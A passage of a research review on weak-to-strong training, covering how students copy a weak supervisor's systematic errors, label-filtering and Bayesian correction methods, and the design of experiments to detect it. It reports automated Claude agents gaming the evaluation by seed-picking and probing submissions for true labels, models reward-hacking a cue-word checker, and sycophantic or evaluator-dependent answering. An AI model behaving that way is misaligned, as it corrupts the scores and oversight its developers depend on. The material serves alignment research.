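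*Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example from two base models, which have had only pretraining. A probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries ranked negated statements the wrong way round. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belonged together, and ignored the word "not".

A probe might compute the correct answer itself instead of finding it in the model's representations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes that could often predict the first digit of the correct sum when the model's answer was wrong. The model may have represented the correct sum, or the probe may have learned to add the two numbers from the model's representations of them. The paper concludes that its evidence doesn't fully establish that probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer.

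### Searching without labels for the task

Finding the truth is harder still when nobody has correct labels for the task itself. Canavan and colleagues tested two families of methods for this situation. Unsupervised methods look for a pattern in the model's activations or answers that has the properties truth should have. Easy-to-hard methods learn from correct labels on an easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, and apply what they learned to the harder task.

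Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Truth fits this objective, but so do many other features. For example, if the prompt mentions that a character agrees with some solution, the probe could predict whether the character would say yes to the statement, because that answer also reverses when the statement is negated.

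Canavan and colleagues tried this with pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. To each prompt they added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random so that it carried no information about which was right. This sycophancy cue reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense affected it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the sycophancy cue does more harm because it is more salient to the model.

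Another experiment used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With prompts about leaning, every method recovered it. With prompts about correctness, the results from all but one group of methods still matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness. Averaging many probes, or combining an unsupervised method with labels from an easy task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

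Fitting an unsupervised probe to more of the relevant data can make the probe worse. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hardest questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts. Recovery with a similar method fell from 54% to 36%.

Training on correct labels for easy questions doesn't guarantee correct answers to hard ones either. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models did well on puzzles in general, but on hard ones they were no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

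Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. But they point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the techniques they tested, so these methods may have the same weakness.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on its own current answers. Burns and colleagues defined it as

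loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(*f*, *w*) + *α* × CE(*f*, *h*)

Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is "true", *w* is the supervisor's, *h* is *f* rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy loss. The weight *α* rises steadily from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training and then stays there. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The formula is equivalent to ordinary training with a different label:

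target = (1 − *α*)*w* + *αh*

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few settings they agreed with the ground truth more often than with the labels they had learned from. Using ground truth instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning when the gap between the models was large. For smaller students, however, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

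To see how it would handle case B, take a long reply that doesn't follow the instruction. Suppose the supervisor gives "compliant" a probability of 0.9, *α* is 0.75 and the rounding threshold is 0.5.

| Student's current probability of "compliant" | Rounded answer | New target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.975 |

A student that already leans towards the right answer can keep it despite the wrong label, but one that leans slightly towards the wrong answer becomes almost certain of it.

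The outcome therefore depends on what the student learns early. In this example, the target stays above 0.5 until *α* reaches 0.44, about 12% of the way through training, even for a student that already has the right answer. If the student learns the length rule in that time, the loss then reinforces it. This is a realistic danger, because in Burns and colleagues' experiments, students overfitted much faster to labels with errors on the longest prompts than to an ordinary supervisor's labels. The loss also failed almost completely when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' method of retraining on confident examples has a similar weakness.

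The method's rounding threshold could help. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch round to "true", because they knew that their tasks had balanced answers. In case B, half of the replies are compliant but the supervisor approves 70%. A student that ranked the long, non-compliant replies below all the compliant ones would round those long replies down to "not compliant". But this correction depends on knowing the true share of compliant replies. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, which in case B would give 70% and bring the error back.

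### Bootstrapping and salience

Bootstrapping replaces one large step from supervisor to student with several smaller ones. The supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Accuracy had levelled off under direct training as the gap between the models grew, but it kept rising with bootstrapping, and the largest students gained most.

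The method worked on chess because students there recovered more of the gap when their supervisors were close to them in size. This did not hold for the other tasks, and in early trials the method produced only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

In a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's labels, a coherent error can pass all the way down. If each of three students copies 90% of the mistakes in its labels, the last one makes 73% of the original mistakes. If the last student would have copied 70% when trained directly on the original labels, the chain brings no benefit. This is plausible because Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes. The first student will also tend to filter out random errors, so the next one receives labels in which the coherent error is more consistent.

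Another approach is to make the intended task more salient to the student before training it on weak labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, including both good and bad replies, without telling it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. It could help when the supervisor's errors follow a rule, if it made quality more salient than that rule. But text prediction doesn't single out the intended task, and it may make length or flattery more salient too.

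### Trust functions

Another way to limit the damage is to remove wrong labels before training. The simplest filter keeps the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

*Trust Functions*, published in June 2026, instead trains a small neural network to predict when the supervisor is wrong. The supervisor first answers questions from a dataset with known answers. The network learns to use the supervisor's internal activations at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer is correct. It then scores the supervisor's answers to new, unlabeled questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

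The next table shows the accuracy of several students. The "unfiltered" students trained on the same number of weak labels, chosen without regard to their quality.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
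| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The paper measures recovery relative to the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR uses the supervisor's accuracy as the baseline. The paper's measure is stricter when the student starts out well ahead of the supervisor. In the first row, the supervisor scored only 43.1, so even the unfiltered student has a PGR of 0.83. By the paper's measure, that student recovered 12% of the possible improvement, and the filtered student recovered 96%.

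Besides removing mistakes, the filter favours easier chess puzzles, which helps smaller students. It also keeps some moves that differ from the official answer but are better according to a chess engine. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones on the same puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell only from 44.1 to 43.6, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. A chain of filtered students, each labeling data for the next, raised the accuracy of the same student to 48.2.

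In case B, the result depends on the source dataset. If it contains long replies with correct labels, the network can learn that the supervisor's approval of a long reply is right only half of the time. A filter that keeps the 600 highest-scoring replies would then keep the short ones, all of them correctly labeled. The student would have to generalize from them to long replies, which is much better than learning from 200 wrong labels. But if the source contains only short replies, the network gets no examples of the supervisor's mistake and can't learn to detect it.

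Trust functions can therefore correct a coherent error if somebody already has correct answers to similar questions. In the paper's experiments, the network worked well on new datasets in the same format but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. According to the paper, the filter may also amplify biases in the supervisor's own representations.

The paper includes a way to limit the share of wrong labels among those the filter keeps, using a small set of correct labels from the new task. The limit treats random and systematic errors the same, so the student could still learn an error rule from the wrong labels that remain. A more basic obstacle is that the method needs the supervisor's activations, which nobody can obtain from a human. A version for human supervisors would have to predict their mistakes from something else, such as the question,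 their answer or the time they took.

### Correcting labels with Bayes' rule

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The student model, with 4 billion parameters, had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Its supervisor had half a billion parameters.

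One of the agents' methods treats the weak label as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The method estimates how often the channel distorts the message and then works back to what the message probably was:

1. Ask the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders. Its average preference serves as the prior.
2. Record the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between wordings, and whether it agrees with the weak label.
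3. Fit a model that predicts the supervisor's error rates from these four quantities.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the weak label, and train the student on the result.
5. Re-estimate the error rates with the trained student's predictions, correct the labels again, and repeat.

Suppose the student initially gives a statement a 0.9 probability of being true, but the weak label is "false". On examples like this one, the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time. The probability that the statement is true is then

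(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

The corrected label is close to "true", so the student's prior outweighs the supervisor's label. If the supervisor were wrong only 10% of the time, the corrected label would be 0.5.

Now suppose that a misleading feature has lowered the student's prior to 0.3. With the same 40% error rate, the result is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.54 ≈ 0.22

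The wrong label stands, although the estimate of the supervisor's error rate is just as accurate as before.

In case B, the supervisor's approval of a long reply carries no information, so a student that correctly models the supervisor's errors would leave its prior unchanged. This is the best result Bayes' rule allows, and it works if the prior is good.

But the method first has to detect that the error rate depends on length, which isn't one of its four quantities. It might detect this indirectly, for instance if the supervisor's confidence differs between long and short replies. The problem is worse if the student's prior also favours long replies. The student and supervisor then agree, so the supervisor looks reliable and the method raises its confidence in the wrong labels. The method uses the student's prior in place of clean labels to distinguish the intended task from the error rule,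 so a mistake in the prior goes uncorrected.

### Would the other automated methods survive a length rule?

The agents found several other methods that beat the human-tuned ones. The last column of this table shows how a supervisor that prefers longer replies would probably affect each one. Wen and colleagues did not test this effect.

| Method | PGR | How it works | Likely response to a length rule |
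|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolutionary search | 0.93 | Gives more weight to labels that match a CCS probe, then adjusts the student until its preferences are confident and don't depend on the order of the replies | "Prefer the longer reply" is confident and doesn't depend on order, so the search doesn't penalize it |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the data whose labels best fit the student's own representation | Length is easy to predict, so the wrong labels may score well |
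| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the labels that the supervisor is most confident about | If the supervisor is sure of its rule, the mistakes come first |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels from which the student learns least | The student learns a simple rule easily, so the labels stay sharp |

Overlap Density is the clearest example of how a sensible filter can go wrong. The filter favours labels that a probe can predict from the student's representation and labels that similar examples share. This removes random errors, because a probe can't predict them from the representation.

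In case B, however, every long reply is labelled "compliant", so its label is very easy to predict and its neighbours mostly share it. Labels on short replies are harder to predict, because they depend on whether the reply follows the instruction. Suppose the filter keeps 250 examples with each label and ranks the long replies highest. All 250 "compliant" examples are then long, and on average 125 of them are mislabelled. All 250 "non-compliant" examples are short. The share of wrong labels has risen from 20% to 25%, and a student could now predict every label from length alone, without learning anything about following instructions.

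This is a worst case. Overlap Density also favours labels the supervisor is moderately unsure about, partly to avoid shortcuts. This preference would make the long replies less likely to be selected if the supervisor were very confident about them, but if it applied its rule with moderate confidence, the preference would also favour the mistakes.

### The results in the laboratory and in production

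The best automated method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached 0.23. The agents took another five days, and Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best automated method, without redesign, also reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

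These are large improvements over an ordinary weak supervisor, and they show that a student's knowledge can make up for many of its supervisor's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about coherent errors, because the supervisor was a small model with a natural mixture of mistakes. A PGR of 0.97 implies that the student copied few of those mistakes, but doesn't show what would happen if the student found the error rule more salient than the task.

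The agents also had help that a real developer would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from the true labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore served as a validation set, or data for choosing between methods. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the true labels. Even honest use of the scores means choosing methods with the help of the true labels. A developer with only weak labels couldn't tell a method that removes an error rule from one that reinforces it.

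Wen and colleagues then tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They traced the problem to the method's first step, where the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they had it choose between A and B without reasoning first. The correction can be no better than the prior it relies on, whether that prior is uninformative, as it was here, or misleading.

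In August, Anthropic (2026) reported a follow-up in which automated researchers trained models to reduce one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy or deception, with results measured on public benchmarks. Anthropic considers this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. This avoids coherent supervisor errors, but only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

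## How can an experiment tell whether the student learned the error rule or the intent?

An experiment can test the student on inputs where the error rule and the intended task give different answers, then compare it with a student trained on labels with the same number of random errors. Overall accuracy and PGR are not enough, because a student that has learned the rule can score the same as one that is worse at everything. Several studies have run parts of this test, but nobody appears to have published a complete one for weak-to-strong training.

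### Two students with the same score

Suppose the error region makes up 20% of inputs. The supervisor is wrong on all of these and right on everything else, so its accuracy is 80%. The strong ceiling is 95%.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy outside the error region | 95% | 84% |
| Accuracy inside the error region | 20% | 64% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| PGR | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 92% | 74% |

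Student A matches the ceiling on ordinary inputs but gives the rule's answer on 80% of the error region, so it has learned the rule. Student B makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs but is usually right where the supervisor is wrong.

Agreement with the supervisor separates these two students, but it isn't a reliable test either. A student that was right on every ordinary input and on 60% of the error region would agree with its supervisor 88% of the time, even though it usually rejected the rule's answer there. The deception score wouldn't help, because it measures mistakes where the supervisor is unsure, and a supervisor can be very confident in a wrong rule.

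In its 2025 research recommendations, Anthropic outlined an experiment on this problem. It compared an advanced model to a student whose teacher is less intelligent, and who learns to write answers that earn high marks despite knowing that they are flawed. The outline has four steps:

1. Start with a correct training signal and deliberately add systematic errors.
2. Make sure the student understands the errors, for example by explaining them in its prompt.
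3. Train the student on the flawed signal, with or without a technique meant to improve it.
4. Score the student against the correct signal.

These steps would show how much performance the student lost, but distinguishing student A from student B would require controls and a more detailed test than a single final score.

### Choosing a rule

Instruction-following is a convenient task because a computer can exactly check many instructions, such as "answer in under 50 words". Suppose the supervisor approves any reply that claims to have complied and judges all other replies correctly. If half of the replies comply, and 40% of each half claim to, the supervisor wrongly approves the 20% of all replies that falsely claim to have complied.

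The experimenters should decide in advance what counts as compliance. *Checking the Checkers* points out that even the intended reward involves a choice about whether a right answer reached through flawed reasoning deserves credit. Similarly, the experimenters need to decide whether a reply complies if it stays under 50 words by ignoring the question. If they settled such cases after seeing the results, they could count the same answer as either a copied error or a success.

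The claims of compliance should also vary in wording. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a collection of tests for AI oversight, the preferred replies in the sycophancy examples often shared the same words, so a model could score well by looking for those words. A student trained on one stock sentence might likewise learn that sentence and ignore claims worded differently. It would then appear to have overcome the error rule when tested with new wording.

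If a student can't detect claims of compliance, it can't learn the error rule, and experimenters could mistake this inability for resistance to the rule. Anthropic suggests explaining the rule in the prompt, which avoids this problem, but the student may treat the explanation as an instruction to follow the rule. Without changing the prompt, experimenters can use a probe to check whether the student represents such claims.

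*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measures, in bits, how hard a feature is to extract. The method reveals the labels in successively longer blocks. It trains a classifier on the blocks revealed so far, counts the bits needed to correct the classifier's predictions for the next block, and adds up these counts. The total is low for a feature that is easy to extract.

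In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to classify sequences of ten numbers. The misleading cue was the presence of the number 2, which required about 400 bits. When the intended feature required about as many bits, the network learned to ignore the cue even if only 0.1% of its training examples showed the cue without the intended feature. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which required nearly 400,000 bits, the network still relied on the cue even when a large share of its training examples were of this kind. Experimenters should therefore measure how many bits claims of compliance and actual compliance each require, because the difference affects what the student learns.

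A probe is only a rough guide to what a model will learn from fine-tuning. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* compared 37 features of text. In one of its 1,326 comparisons, the training data contained only Spanish code and English prose, so a model could tell them apart by language or by the presence of code. The test used Spanish prose and English code to show which feature the model had learned.

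The project gave each feature a strength score, like a chess rating, and the stronger feature won about 92% of the fine-tuning contests. But strengths measured with probes had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with those measured by fine-tuning. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the probes read the activations just before the model answered. According to the write-up, its overall explanation has about an 80% chance of being correct, and at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong.

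The experimenters could run the same kind of comparison before introducing any errors. They would train a student on replies that either comply and claim to comply or do neither, then test it on replies that falsely claim compliance. The result would show which feature the student learns when the labels fit both equally well.

### Controls with the same number of errors

The main control is a student trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. However, the rule also raises the share of "compliant" labels from 50% to 70%, whereas flipping a random 20% of labels leaves the share at 50%. A student trained on the rule might therefore become more lenient towards all replies without learning anything about claims. A second control can rule this out by marking a random 40% of the non-compliant replies as compliant. This produces the same error rate and the same share of "compliant" labels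 as the rule, but nothing in a reply predicts whether its label is wrong.

Experimenters also need to test the student before training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with users about simple sums. The model accepted 47.4% of the users' wrong answers before training and 47.9% after ordinary training on this reward. Experimenters who tested it only after training could have wrongly attributed this behavior to the reward.

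### Separating the claim from the compliance

The most informative part of the experiment is a test set that contains all four combinations of claim and compliance. The table shows how three students would judge them:

| Reply | Learned the intended task | Learned the supervisor's rule | Learned only to look for claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies and says so | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
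| Complies without saying so | Compliant | Compliant | Not compliant |
| Falsely claims to comply | Not compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| Does neither | Not compliant | Not compliant | Not compliant |

Replies that falsely claim to comply show whether the student has learned the error, and replies that comply without saying so show whether it still checks compliance at all. Lovering and colleagues scored such groups separately, though they often had trouble writing natural sentences that had the intended feature but no misleading cue. Here that is easy, because the experimenters can delete the claim of compliance.

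Experimenters should also test pairs of replies that are identical except that one claims compliance. Otherwise, replies that claim compliance may differ from others in length or tone, and the student could be responding to that difference. If adding the claim to a failed reply changes the student's verdict, the claim itself caused the change.

Experimenters need to compare the student's scores inside the error region with those of the control students and the ceiling. Student B gave the rule's answer on 36% of the inputs in that region. If a student trained on random errors did so equally often, B may not have copied the rule, and those inputs may just be hard. The test set also needs enough false claims, because an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 200 of them but 16 points with only 10.

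An experiment needs to separate the two features deliberately, even if it uses a new dataset. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the automated researchers found that they could group computer programs by which model had written them and use the group to predict whether a program was correct. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data scored well even on test data meant to be different, presumably because it contained the same patterns.

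Finally, the experimenters could reverse the rule, so that the supervisor rejects every reply that claims compliance. In the feature-strength contests, reversing which features occurred together sometimes changed which one the model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. If a student copies a supervisor that accepts replies claiming compliance but not one that rejects them, its earlier training has probably already inclined it to trust such claims.

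### Finding the switching point

So far, every label in the error region has been wrong. The next step is to correct a random share of them and find how large that share must be before the student switches from the rule's answer to the intended one.

The Bayesian calculation used earlier gives an idea of what to expect. With the same assumptions, each label in the error region favours the hypothesis that predicted it by a factor of 19, or about 4.25 bits. Let *n* be the number of training examples in the region, *c* the share with correct labels, and *b* the student's initial preference for the intended task in bits. The two hypotheses are equally likely when

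*b* + 4.25*n*(2*c* − 1) = 0

which gives a switching point of

*c* = ½ − *b*/(8.5*n*)

| Examples in the error region | Student initially favours the intended task by 20 bits | Student initially favours the rule by 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% correct | 74% correct |
| 100 | 48% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 49.8% | 50.2% |

With 1,000 examples, students with opposite preferences switch at almost the same point. An experiment with a lot of data would therefore reveal little about what the student was inclined to learn, so experimenters should repeat it with much smaller datasets. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the direction of the effect should be similar.

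The experimenters should also vary the number and the share of correct labels separately. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of examples that contradicted the cue from 0 to 50%, but their synthetic training sets had a fixed size, so the number rose with the share. In *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the number of such examples mattered, not their share of the data. The formula suggests an explanation, since those examples all had correct labels and each one added evidence for the intended feature, with no wrong labels to offset it. In weak-to-strong training, wrong labels do offset that evidence, so the balance between correct and wrong labels should matter as well.

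The student's probabilities are more informative than its verdicts. If 30% of the labels on false claims are correct and the student gives the correct verdict a probability of about 0.3, it has probably learned how often the labels are right, although its top answer is still wrong. A probability near 0 or 1 would suggest that it has settled on one hypothesis.

Repeated training runs are essential near the switching point. When two features were about equally strong in the feature-strength contests, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. An average over such runs can therefore describe behavior that no individual student showed.

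### Size, data and training time

A small student may not copy the error rule after brief training but might copy it later, and a larger student might behave differently. Experimenters should therefore vary the student's size, the amount of data and the length of training while keeping the supervisor's labels fixed. If they also changed the supervisor, the errors would change, and they could not separate the effect of a larger gap in ability from the effect of different errors.

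A larger student might be more likely to learn the intent, or more likely to learn the error rule. Larger students copied fewer of an ordinary supervisor's mistakes, but the Bayesian account suggests that a sufficiently strong student will learn to imitate its supervisor exactly. In the feature-strength project, harmfulness was a much stronger feature in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 1.7 billion, and sycophancy and lying were somewhat stronger. Whether this helps depends on whether the strengthened feature belongs to the intended task or to the error rule.

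Testing the student at regular intervals during training would show whether it learns the intended task first and the error rule later. A final score alone would not distinguish such a student from one that followed the error rule from the start.

### When the student writes the reply

In the experiment so far, the student judges replies that somebody else wrote. In a flattery condition, the student should write its own replies, because it can then produce whatever the supervisor likes. The experimenters would record separately how often the student flatters and how often it complies.

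The result of such an experiment can depend on which error the supervisor makes. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, although they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

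To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse, while those that went with better answers usually led to a plateau. Flattery can likewise be compatible with a good reply, as when a model praises the user, or conflict with one, as when it endorses the user's false belief. An experiment should test both kinds, because testing only praise could make flattery look harmless.

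Accuracy can also recover while the model still follows the error rule. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth training step. In runs that would otherwise have levelled off, this mostly restored accuracy, but the models usually kept producing the cue and combined it with correct reasoning. A researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the models had unlearned the rule.

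It also matters which behaviour the rewards favour. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, correcting a user's wrong answer earned 1 point and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. If those values were evenly spread, agreeing also earned 1 point on average, so ordinary training did not push the model overall towards or away from agreeing with wrong answers. This may be why its behaviour barely changed. A clear test would reward agreeing more than correcting by a known amount.

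### What each result would mean

The experimenters should write down their predictions before training, because many different results could seem to support either side.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The student approves false claims far more often than both control students do, and adding a claim to a failed reply changes its verdict | It learned the error rule |
| It does nearly as well as the ceiling on false claims, even with more data and longer training | It learned the intended task |
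| It rejects false claims early in training and approves them later | It learned the intended task first and then the rule |
| It approves false claims and rejects compliant replies that make no claim | It learned only the cue |
| It approves more replies of every kind, as the second control student does | It became more lenient |
| It does badly on false claims, but so does the ceiling student | Those replies are hard to judge |
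| Some training runs follow the rule and others the intended task | The two are closely matched, and chance decides |
| It follows the rule only when it recognizes the supervisor | Ambiguous |

The optimistic hypothesis, that labels only need to point to something the student already knows, predicts a switching point well below 50% when data is limited. If greater capability helps, larger students should also switch at a lower share of correct labels. The pessimistic hypothesis predicts that larger students will need a higher share of correct labels, especially if they understand the supervisor well. A switching point near 50% with abundant data would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict it.

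### A student that recognizes its supervisor

Suppose a student approves false claims when the prompt looks like its training data but judges them correctly when the format changes. It may have learned the intended task and, separately, what this supervisor tends to say. Or it may have tied the error rule to the format without learning anything about the supervisor.

Harris and colleagues deliberately trained models to make their answers depend on the supervisor. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the reward for agreement matched the description. When given a description of a strict evaluator, which they had never encountered in training, the models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.6% for models trained with randomly shuffled descriptions. Acceptance rose again as the described evaluator became more permissive. The 21.6%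 average covers nine training runs, of which six learned to use the descriptions well and three did not.

In this experiment, a strict evaluator's verdict is the same as the correct answer, so the result can't show whether the model was reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator. To tell which, experimenters could describe a careful supervisor who makes one known mistake, such as always counting a hyphenated word as two words when the instruction counts it as one. A student that predicts its supervisor would repeat that mistake. If it also gave the right answer when the prompt asked for the truth and mentioned no supervisor, it would have kept its knowledge of both the supervisor's mistake and the correct rule.

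Such a student could be useful to a developer, because the right prompt might get correct answers from it. It could also be dangerous, because in ordinary use it might keep giving the supervisor's wrong answers.

### Has anyone run this experiment?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the complete design. The closest attempt in weak-to-strong training is the original 2023 comparison of six error structures, which relied mainly on PGR.

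Egashira and colleagues came closest to this test. They compared chosen error rules with random errors at rates of 20% and 50% and tracked true accuracy throughout training. However, a computer program checked the answers, so there was no weak supervisor. Their two main models also came from different families, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of model size. Lovering and colleagues and the feature-strength project carefully separated cues from intended features, but their labels were correct.

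*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted cues in training data for several tasks, including instruction-following. In one version, 10% of the examples required a special word, such as "Amen", at the end of every sentence, and the replies always included it. The cues accompanied correct answers in training, so the experiment tests whether a model relies on a coincidence, but not whether it copies a supervisor's mistakes.

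*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* instead studied errors that nobody had planted. The researchers preregistered their plan, measured where an existing set of software tests wrongly accepted programs, and then checked how training responded. Natural errors are more realistic than designed ones, but experimenters can't vary them freely to find a switching point.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Testing four student sizes, three amounts of data and seven proportions of correct labels, with five repetitions each, would require 420 training runs. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter student in under two hours per run, so 420 runs at that size would take less than 840 hours. The automated researchers in their study used about 800 hours in total.
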